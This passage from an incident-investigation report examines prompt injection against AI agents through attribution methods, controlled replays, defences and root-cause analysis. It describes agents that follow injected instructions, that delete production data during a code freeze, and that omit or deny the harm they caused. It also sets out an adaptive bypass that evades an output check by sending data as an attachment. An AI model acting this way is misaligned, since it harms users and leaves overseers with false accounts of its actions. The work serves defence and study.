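The main injection tests used contexts that averaged about 10,000 to 18,000 words, with the same malicious instruction inserted in five places. AttnTrace picked five passages each time, and 96% to 99% of its picks were malicious. It found 78% to 85% of all the malicious passages. When the model was instead asked to cite the passages behind its answer, only 21% to 25% of its citations were malicious.

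Removing one passage at a time also worked badly, with 17% to 21% of picks correct. If an instruction appears five times and an investigator removes one copy, the other four can still produce the same answer, so the investigator could wrongly rule out the instruction as the cause.

In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attention to find the words that guided a tool call. Their method, AttnLocate, detected 93.4% of successful attacks with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. The overlap between the words it marked and the true instruction averaged 0.743, where 1 is a perfect match. Detection fell from 97% for contexts of up to 256 tokens to 86% for those above 2,048 tokens, a length that a morning's email could easily exceed.

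Chen, Sun and colleagues tested two simpler methods that calculate how likely the model was to take the recorded action. Removing each part of the session in turn ranked the main cause first for about 60% of unsafe actions in two of the benchmark's three sources. The other method, revealing the session one part at a time, did so for 34% of unsafe actions overall.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Main result | Source |
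|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLocate | The suspect document | Missed 2% to 4% of injected reviews | Jia and colleagues |
| DriftNet | The session log and the user's known contacts | Found the entry point in 98.7% of attacked synthetic sessions | Pinjari and Saint-Germain |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights from the original model or a substitute | 96% to 99% of picks correct | Wang, Geng and colleagues |
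| AttnLocate | Attention weights from the original model | Detected 93.4% of successful attacks | Gao and colleagues |
| Removing one part at a time | The probability of the recorded action | Ranked the cause first for about 60% of unsafe actions in two sources | Chen, Sun and colleagues |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Any of these methods could help the team choose a passage to test, but none is accurate enough to replace the test.

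### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An investigator could ask the assistant why it sent the list, and the answer might be a useful lead, but agents often omit or deny harm. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 77 of 136 harmful sessions and GPT-5.6-luna in 18 of 49.

When a model explains an earlier action, it generates new text from the context it has at that point, which may still contain the injection. The injection may include instructions to hide the action or cite the wrong source. The model might also agree with an investigator's suggestion that a certain email misled it, even if the email had no effect.

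Wang and colleagues therefore do not count an agent's explanation as evidence of a cause. They use transcripts only to describe what the agent had seen before it acted. To determine whether harm occurred, they use ordinary code that checks the files, database rows, sent mail and network log at the end of the session.

### How ROGUE-AI tests a reported cause

In their ROGUE-AI framework, Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim about cause and effect, and test the claim by running agents with and without the suspected cause.

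The claim has five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, the agent's action and the resulting harm. In the Replit rebuild, the task is to fix a bug in a demonstration application, and the environment is a code repository under a code freeze. The hazard is that the project's tests use the production database. The action is running those tests, and the harm is the loss of production records.

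If the report is right, harm should be more likely with the hazard than without it. For a given model, the size of the effect is:

```
effect = Pr(harm | do(hazard)) − Pr(harm | do(no hazard))
```

"Pr" means probability, and "do" means the experimenter decides whether the hazard is present. This matters because incidents in ordinary use may differ in many ways at once.

ROGUE-AI estimates the effect in five steps:

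1. **Build two versions.** The incident version contains the hazard, and the matched control is the same except that it lacks the hazard. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database. For an injection, the control has neutral text of equal length in the same position.
2. **Check that the hazard matters.** A script that acts recklessly has to cause harm in the incident version and no harm in the control.
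3. **Check that the comparison is fair.** Code compares the files, tools and prompts of the two versions. A model from a different company than the one that built them checks that normal work leads to the hazard, and that the builder has not added any pressure or hints that the report lacks.
4. **Run the agent several times in each version.** One run is not enough, because the same model may choose differently next time.
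5. **Compare the two harm rates.** A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large in the expected direction if the hazard had no effect.

The neutral text in the first step keeps the context the same length and everything else in its usual position. If the experimenter deleted the whole email instead, the agent might behave differently just because it had one fewer message to handle.

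The researchers also correct for the number of tests, because some of the 108 comparisons would look convincing by chance. They call a cause "supported" if the corrected probability is below 0.05. They call a result "suggestive" if harm occurred in the incident version but the difference did not meet that threshold.

### What the replays found

Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the incident versions and in at most 1% of control sessions. Of the 108 rebuilds, 32 were supported, 23 were suggestive, 51 produced no harm in the main runs, and two had no control.

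The researchers then looked into why the 51 had failed. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of them without any change to the rebuild. Another 16 produced harm after the researchers corrected the rebuild, for example by giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product. The other 12 never produced harm, so ROGUE-AI reproduced 96 of the 108, or 89%.

This percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rebuild counts as reproduced if a single session with the hazard causes harm, and the model may be older than those now in use. The 32 supported cases better show how often replay gave statistical support for a cause in current models.

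In the main runs, rebuilds of twelve published injection exploits caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. When eight of them were later rerun, some with changes, the older GPT-4.1-mini reproduced five, while the five current models each reproduced between zero and four. An injection that fails on today's model may therefore still have caused an incident last year.

The verdicts were stable when the researchers repeated 15 rebuilds 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Every rebuild that had caused harm before did so again, and the others still caused none. The controls produced no harm in 600 sessions. However, small samples gave only rough rates of harm. One rebuild caused harm in one of its three original sessions and in 12 of its 30 repeats.

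Results were less consistent when a different builder worked from the same report. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the earlier versions, and only six rebuilds matched the earlier version on whether the incident recurred. Seven of the rebuilds that caused harm had no control version that was identical except for the hazard. A company that replays its own session can use its records for details that a public report would leave out.

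### Changing one thing at the harmful step

A matched control tests a cause that someone has already proposed. To look for other causes, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions and stopped each one just before the first harmful step. They had the same model choose its next step five times with the original context, and five times after each of several edits. Each edit made a single change, such as removing the task's request for the harmful step, removing a third party's text, repeating the user's rule or adding a warning about the hazard.

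An edit counted as a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. The uncertainty ranges for the rates before and after the edit also had to not overlap. With five tries each, the ranges are separate only if harm falls from five out of five to none, so the method probably misses weaker causes.

| Result | Sessions (of 208) |
|---|---|
| At least one edit removed the harm | 118 |
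| Removing the task's request or pressure worked | 63 |
| A warning about the hazard worked, early or late | 53 |
| Removing a third party's text worked, with no attacker involved | 21 |
| Removing an attacker's text worked | 13 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 |
| The harmful choice was a rare slip | 14 |

In 62 sessions, more than one edit prevented the harm, so finding one cause does not exclude another. Showing that text caused an action also does not show that its author intended harm. In 21 sessions, removing a third party's text prevented harm even though there was no attacker, so a replay alone could have suggested an attack.

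### Replaying session 418

The accounts team can run the same test on its own incident. It builds an isolated copy of the assistant with the same model version, system prompt, tools and stored emails, but replaces the mail gateway with a fake one that records messages without delivering them. Before the first run, the team defines harm as a tool call to send the supplier list outside the company.

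The team runs 15 replays with the original email and another 15 in which neutral text of the same length replaces only the passage that asks for the list. If the team replaced the whole email, it could not tell whether the request or something else, such as the sender or subject, had caused the action.

Suppose the assistant sends the list in 9 of the 15 replays with the passage and in none of the 15 without it. If the passage made no difference, any 9 of the 30 replays would be equally likely to be the harmful ones. There are 14,307,150 ways to choose 9 replays from 30, and 5,005 of them use only replays with the passage, so the probability of this result by chance is about 0.00035.

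Other results would be less clear:

| Harm with the passage | Harm without it | Probability by chance | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.00035 | The passage caused the action in the replays |
| 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.0498 | The passage probably had an effect, but the evidence is borderline |
| 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.24 | Nothing is settled |
| 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 0.14 | The assistant often sends the list anyway, and the passage may or may not add to this |

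With 2 harmful replays against none, the team needs more runs. If the rates stayed the same over 45 replays of each kind, the result would be 6 harmful replays against none, and the probability would fall to about 0.013. The team should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks convincing makes a false positive more likely.

The team also has to account for how many passages it tests. If it tested 20 harmless emails at the 0.05 level, one could appear to have caused the action just by chance. A strict correction multiplies each result's probability by the number of tests, in this case 20. The 9-to-0 result would still be significant, at 0.007, but the 4-to-0 result would not.

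The assistant sent the list in 9 of 15 replays, which suggests that it does so in roughly 60% of sessions like this one. With only 15 replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. This rate is not the probability that the email caused the incident; the evidence that it did comes from comparing these replays with the controls.

Five harmful replays in the control group would suggest that the assistant was sending the list without being asked, perhaps because it had misread the clerk's request. The team could replay the session with a clearer request and see whether it still sent the list.

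The team can replay the full session or start just before the harmful tool call, as Wang and colleagues did. A full replay may take a different path before it reaches the email. Starting later avoids this, but the context may already contain the assistant's notes about the email. If a note repeats the request, the assistant may still make the harmful call after the team removes the original passage, and the team may wrongly rule out the email as the cause.

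### What a replay can miss

A replay shows what the agent tends to do under the conditions tested, but it cannot establish with certainty what happened inside the model during the incident. The conclusion therefore also depends on how closely the test conditions match those of the incident.

Replays can miss a real cause by chance. If an injection works once in 100 attempts, 15 replays will probably produce no harm. Zero harmful sessions out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 20%, and zero out of 30 are compatible with a rate of about 11%.

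Testing with a different model from the one in the incident can mislead investigators in either direction. In the Replit rebuild, current models deleted the production records in about half the sessions overall, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of 60 repeated sessions. A team that tested only that model might have concluded that the shared database was harmless.

Public reports often lack context. Seven of the 12 cases that ROGUE-AI never reproduced involved destructive commands or cloud systems. The reports on those seven described the command but little of the conversation and tool results that led to it. A company with full records can avoid this problem, but one that saved only the tool calls would also have to guess at the missing context.

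### How access affects certainty

The tests investigators can run depend on how much of the system they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish white-box access, which includes the model's internals and training data, from grey-box access to logs, prompts, documents and tool calls. With black-box access, an investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside the system.

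| Access | Typical investigator | Tests available for session 418 | Strongest reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Replay on the exact version, attention methods, and checks of the training data | The passage caused the action, with some evidence of how it influenced the model |
| Grey-box | The company | Log checks, and replay on the version the provider still offers | The passage causes the action in that version |
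| Black-box | A regulator or outside expert | Comparison of messages, and tests on a substitute model | The passage can cause such an action in a similar model |

In a hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and later makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has grey-box access and examines a document the assistant had retrieved. The document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, so the firm reaches only a medium-confidence conclusion. The model's provider links the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. A regulator can confirm the harmful pattern with a substitute model but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or its input.

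In that case, the firm might have blamed the document if it had relied only on timing and matching details. It avoided doing so by applying the third test, even though it could not see the actual cause.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat grey-box findings as partial and uncertain. That may be too cautious when a company has complete records and can still call the same model version. A matched replay does not require access to the model's internals, and a result of 9 against 0 would be strong evidence that the passage changes the assistant's behaviour, although it would not explain why the model complied.

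White-box access does not guarantee an answer either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe methods such as tracing behaviour to training data as indicators of a cause rather than proof, because these methods are often approximate in large models. Gao and colleagues tested their attention method on open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, so its accuracy on the largest commercial models is unknown.

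Investigators without access to the original model can run AttnTrace on an open substitute such as Llama-3.1-8B. The result shows which passages influence the substitute, but the original model may respond differently to them. Investigators have no established way to express how much uncertainty this adds.

Providers can change a model without notice, so even the accounts team may not be able to prove that it tested the right version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped record linking an observed action to the exact model version and settings behind it, but no standard for this exists yet. Until one does, the team should include the model version and date of its replays in its report, and ask the provider whether the model has changed since session 418.

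## Is the injection the root cause, or the missing check?

Suppose the replays show that the suspect email caused the accounts assistant to send the supplier list, and the log shows that the assistant had no rule about recipients and needed no approval. A rule against sending the full list outside the company would have stopped the message, whatever the email contained.

A root cause is a cause whose removal would have prevented the incident and which the repair should address. Removing either the email or the gap in the rules would have prevented the leak, so the dispute is about which one the company's repair should address.

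### The case for blaming the injection

The assistant had the same permissions every day, so the permissions alone don't explain why the list leaked in session 418 and not in session 417. The email explains the difference. Someone wrote that email to obtain the list, and a report that mentions only poor design would leave out the attack. Naming the injection also prompts the team to look for other copies of the email and warn other recipients.

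The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the types of flaw behind software vulnerabilities, partly supports this view. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the list. Its entry *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside input from the developer's directions. Analysts may cite this entry as the root cause of a real vulnerability. However, MITRE places the flaw in the product, not in the attacker's text, and warns that an indirect injection may have a different root cause.

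The entry rates input sanitisation as highly effective. In its example, a program takes two identification numbers as input and can reject anything else. The accounts assistant can't do the same, because a supplier's email has no fixed format. A filter would have to recognise malicious requests in ordinary prose, and David C warns that attackers can reword them in endless ways to get past a list of forbidden phrases.

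### The case for blaming the design

On this view, a design that depends on models never obeying outside text is already faulty, because they sometimes will. David C advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to send out the supplier list, so the assistant should not be able to send it while handling a stranger's email.

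This approach also covers accidents, which make up most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued. Government agencies have similar concerns about permissions. CISA (2026) listed privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks when it announced joint guidance with five partner agencies on AI agents.

The weakness of this position is that hindsight can make any permission look excessive. Removing an agent's tools would stop it from sending a supplier list to anyone, but would also stop it from answering suppliers. "Excessive permissions" is therefore a useful finding only if investigators name a permission the task did not need, or a check that would have blocked the harmful call and let normal work continue.

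MITRE also has a label for the missing check, *CWE-1426* (improper validation of generative AI output), but discourages analysts from applying it to real vulnerabilities. *CWE-1426* says that people often misapply the label and that its definition may change. It advises analysts to look first for an older weakness, such as code injection when a program runs the model's output directly. It calls prompt injection "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". Many cases resemble second-order SQL injection, in which hostile text reaches the vulnerable component through another part of the system.

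MITRE adds that early research on a new technology tends to focus on attacks and their effects rather than the underlying weaknesses. This may be one reason reports so often name prompt injection as the cause.

Counting the labels in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues won't settle whether the injection or the missing check is the root cause, because the catalogue uses "unchecked authority" only as a last resort. An incident with both would normally count as an injection.

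### The case for a chain of causes

Safety engineers usually reject the search for a single cause. Aviation investigators classify causes at four levels: the organisation, supervision, the conditions for an unsafe act, and the act itself. Ezell and colleagues adapted this approach to AI agents, sorting causes into three groups. The table applies these groups to session 418.

| Group | What it covers | Cause in session 418 | Repair |
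|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the system prompt and the scaffolding | The scaffolding had no rule about recipients | An output check |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A stranger's email reached an assistant that could send any record | A filter or narrower permissions |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model treated the email's request as part of its task | A better-trained model |

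Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors make them possible. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible faults in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people.

A model may follow an injection because it fails to recognise it, which is an error of understanding, or despite recognising it, which is an error of decision. The browser tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors of decision are common, since models asked to classify the page usually flagged the same injections they had followed. Teaching a model to recognise more injections may not help in such cases.

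This approach is useful mainly because it gives the model's developer, the company and the user each something to repair. However, a long list of causes does not show which repair should come first. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their three groups overlap, and want investigators to use whichever category helps them find a repair. The groups describe the agent and its surroundings, but cover the organisation that runs the agent less than the aviation system does.

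### How the three views apply to Cline

The unauthorised release of Cline's command-line tool shows why the organisation matters. Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, according to his timeline in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). After getting no answer, he wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, when he received only a ticket number.

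On 10 February, the day after Khan published the flaw, someone anonymously told him that they held valid credentials for publishing Cline. He forwarded the message to the company, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens. But the npm token was still active, and six days later someone used it to publish the unauthorised release.

| Cause | What would have happened without it | Repair |
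|---|---|---|
| An injection in a public issue (likely, but unconfirmed) | The intruder would have needed another way in | A filter or a better-trained model |
| Claude's access to the shell | An injection could not have run commands | Narrower permissions |
| A cache shared with the release job | Altered files would not have reached that job | Separate storage |
| The unanswered report | Cline could have closed the route up to 39 days earlier | A monitored mailbox and response deadlines |
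| The unrevoked token | The token would not have worked on 17 February | A test of every revoked credential |

Blaming the injection is hardest to justify here because nobody has published the issue that contained it. Claude ran the injected command every time in Khan's tests on a copy of the project, so the route worked. Khan also found signs of tampering in the release job dating from 31 January to 3 February, but he says it is unclear whether the intruder got in through the issue-sorting job.

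The design explanation does not depend on that missing evidence. Anyone on GitHub could write text that an agent with shell access would read, which breaks the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the author whose text it reads. But the design does not explain why the token still worked eight days after Cline learned of the danger. Only the chain of causes includes that failure, and investigators have to add the organisational level to the three groups to record it.

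Cline's repairs follow the second and third views. It removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and limited any future automation to read-only access with no shell. Each new release also carries a cryptographic record linking it to its source code. The repairs it announced do not include an injection filter or a change of model.

### How the label decides the repair

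Whoever writes the incident report influences what the company spends money on. Each of the four most likely fixes for session 418 would protect the company against different future events.

| What the report blames | Likely repair | A reworded email | The same leak by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email | An input filter | May get through | Not covered |
| The model's obedience | A better-trained model | Less likely to work | Depends on the mistake |
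| Excessive permissions | No access to the full list during mail work | Cannot obtain the list | Prevented |
| The missing check | A rule against sending the list outside | Blocked if the rule recognises the content | Blocked on the same condition |

The lower two rows look better in theory, but a rule can have loopholes and a narrow permission can block legitimate work. Wang and colleagues measured both effects.

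### What happened when researchers added defences

Wang and colleagues also tested about half of their rebuilt incidents with defences taken from the original reports or from vendors' fixes. For some of these, they wrote an adaptive variant, designed to get past the defence and produce the same harmful result. The table shows the combined results for their five main models.

| Kind of defence | Harmful sessions with the defence | Harmful sessions with the adaptive variant |
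|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Each kind of defence ran on a different mix of incidents, so comparisons between rows are not fair. Changes within a row are more informative, although the adaptive variants also covered only some of the incidents.

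Defences based on instructions and labels include marking outside text as data, adding a rule to the system prompt, and having another language model monitor the agent's actions. How well they worked depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions, including all six with an adaptive variant. A company that relies on these defences should therefore retest them whenever it changes models.

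Checks on tool calls include lists of permitted actions, restricted credentials and spending limits. They worked well until someone targeted their loopholes. In one rebuild, a check searched outgoing messages for account balances but skipped attachments, so the adaptive variant instructed the agent to send the balances in an attachment. A rule that inspected only the text of the accounts assistant's emails would also miss the supplier list if it were sent as an attachment.

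Data-flow tracking follows information from its source to its destination, so changing the format of a message helps an attacker less. In the few adaptive sessions that still caused harm, the agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The result supports provenance rules like the one that would stop the supplier list, though 62 sessions are too few to show how well such rules would work against a persistent attacker.

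#### Approving a tool by name

What a check compares can matter as much as whether it exists. In one rebuilt incident, an outside publisher changed a tool after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the software compared a hash of the tool's description with the approved hash before each call.

An incident report that records only that the user had approved the tool would hide this difference. Checking the hash would also miss a server that starts behaving differently while its description stays the same, because the hash only reveals changes to the description.

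#### What the defences cost

A defence can prevent harm simply by preventing work. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded how often the agent also finished the user's task. These are the results for GPT-5.6-luna:

| Defence | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 94 of 234 (40%) |
| Confirmation | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| Checks on tool calls | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 18 of 27 (67%) |

The higher figures suggest that tracking data left most tasks possible, but they do not show that it makes an agent more capable, because the rows again cover different incidents. Confirmation may have reduced completion because the agent stopped to wait, or because the simulated user refused a step that the task needed. The other four models completed 75% of their tasks with confirmation and 58% without any defence, so the effect on completion is not the same for every model.

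#### Warnings for accidents

Wang and colleagues also tested a fix for accidents. After each tool result, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that running the tests would delete the production data. They tested it on the incidents that each model had repeated most often. Most of these involved no attacker, and without the warning, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions.

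With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62%. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the user's rule left it at 67% to 80%. The warning works only if someone knows the hazard in advance and the model heeds it, so separate credentials for the production database would be safer.

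### Can more training fix the model?

If investigators blame the model for obeying the injection, the natural fix is to train it on injections that have worked. Developers use automated tools to find these in large numbers. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool that finds a larger number of successful attacks also produces a more resistant agent.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. PISmith collected more successful attacks on both models. The researchers then trained each model on each tool's collection of attacks by two methods. One taught the model to copy correct actions, and the other, reinforcement learning, rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks and recorded the highest number of tasks that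 any one attack hijacked.

| Model and method | Attacks collected (RL-Hammer, PISmith) | Tasks hijacked, of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 and 7,132 | 11 and 19 | 55% and 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 4,282 and 7,132 | 6 and 5 | 49% and 54% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 and 1,783 | 10 and 11 | 30% and 26% |
| Llama-8B, copying | 1,671 and 1,783 | 6 and 8 | 15% and 16% |

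The larger collection produced the more easily hijacked agent in three of the four comparisons. In two of those three, the agents differed by only one or two tasks, so the finding depends mainly on the gap between 11 and 19 in the top row. By the one-sided test used for session 418, a gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The collections also came from different tools, so size was not the only difference between them. The experiment shows that more attacks do not guarantee a stronger defence, but it is weaker evidence that they make the defence worse.

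Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Even the version that lost 19 tasks was therefore probably more resistant than the original, so the result does not show that training is worse than no training.

He and his colleagues think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attack can count as new when only its phrasing has changed. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick but few others.

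Training sometimes severely reduced the models' ability to do ordinary work. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 62% of ordinary tasks and Llama-8B completed 40%. Training Llama-8B to copy correct actions gave it some of the lowest hijacking figures in the table, but it then completed only about one in six ordinary tasks. Some of its apparent resistance to hijacking may be failure to act.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, groups attacks by the trick they use and rewards the attack tool for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to consider whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, persistent attackers hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested, and the trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model. Training therefore looks like a more promising repair than the table suggests, but the developers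 were testing their own system, and only on small models. The accounts assistant would still need an output check even if only 10% of attacks succeeded.

### Combining repairs

Companies don't have to choose only one repair. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google combines several for the Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs:

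- Fixed rules require user confirmation, clean up web addresses and limit which tools the assistant may use in sequence.
- Trained classifiers and separate language models look for injections.
- Further training makes Gemini itself better at ignoring injected instructions.

Some layers can also be updated faster than others. Google can change a fixed rule through a central configuration as soon as it learns of an attack, while retraining a model takes longer. Google adds each new attack to a catalogue and generates variants of it for training and testing. The findings of He and colleagues suggest checking whether these variants use new tricks or only new wording.

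Google measures a repair by running simulated attacks on its products with and without it. This works like a matched control, and an accounts department could test a single new rule the same way. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often and that its routine work has not suffered, but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer of defense contributes.

Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. An email worded to get past a classifier may also get past a second model, but its wording does not affect a fixed rule about attachments. After an incident, investigators should therefore explain why each layer the injection passed through failed to stop it.

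### What a good incident report should state

The report on session 418 should include both the email and the missing check. A fair summary would be: "An outside email caused the assistant to send the supplier list, and the company had no rule to stop it." The rest of the report should give readers enough evidence to test both claims.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports identify the exact model and system version, its settings, and each tool's version and abilities. They also ask for the relevant parts of the activity log, with sensitive details removed, and archived copies of public documentation as it stood at the time. A report should also include the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the tool result just before the harmful action. Wang and colleagues seldom found these in public reports.

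| What to state | Example for session 418 |
|---|---|
| The harm and how the team confirmed it | The mail gateway delivered the supplier list to address-X |
| The system involved | Model 5.2 and configuration 52, with the system prompt and tool versions |
| The order of events | The clerk's request, the email and the tool call, with times |
| The evidence for an injection | Harm in 9 of 15 replays with the passage and 0 of 15 without it |
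| What each check did | The format check passed, no rule covered recipients, and approval was not required |
| Decisions by people | Who allowed the assistant to send mail without approval, and whether anyone had warned them |
| Repairs and their tests | How often the new rule blocks the list, and how often it blocks ordinary replies |
| What remains unknown | Why the model complied, and who controls address-X |

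Cline's post-mortem does several of these things well. It admits the company's own mistakes, explains how staff checked earlier releases, and connects the repairs to those mistakes. But it does not say whether the intruder actually used an injection, or list this as an open question. It also omits the anonymous warning of 10 February, which would have helped other companies understand how a team can keep wrongly believing that a token was revoked, even after someone directly challenges that belief.
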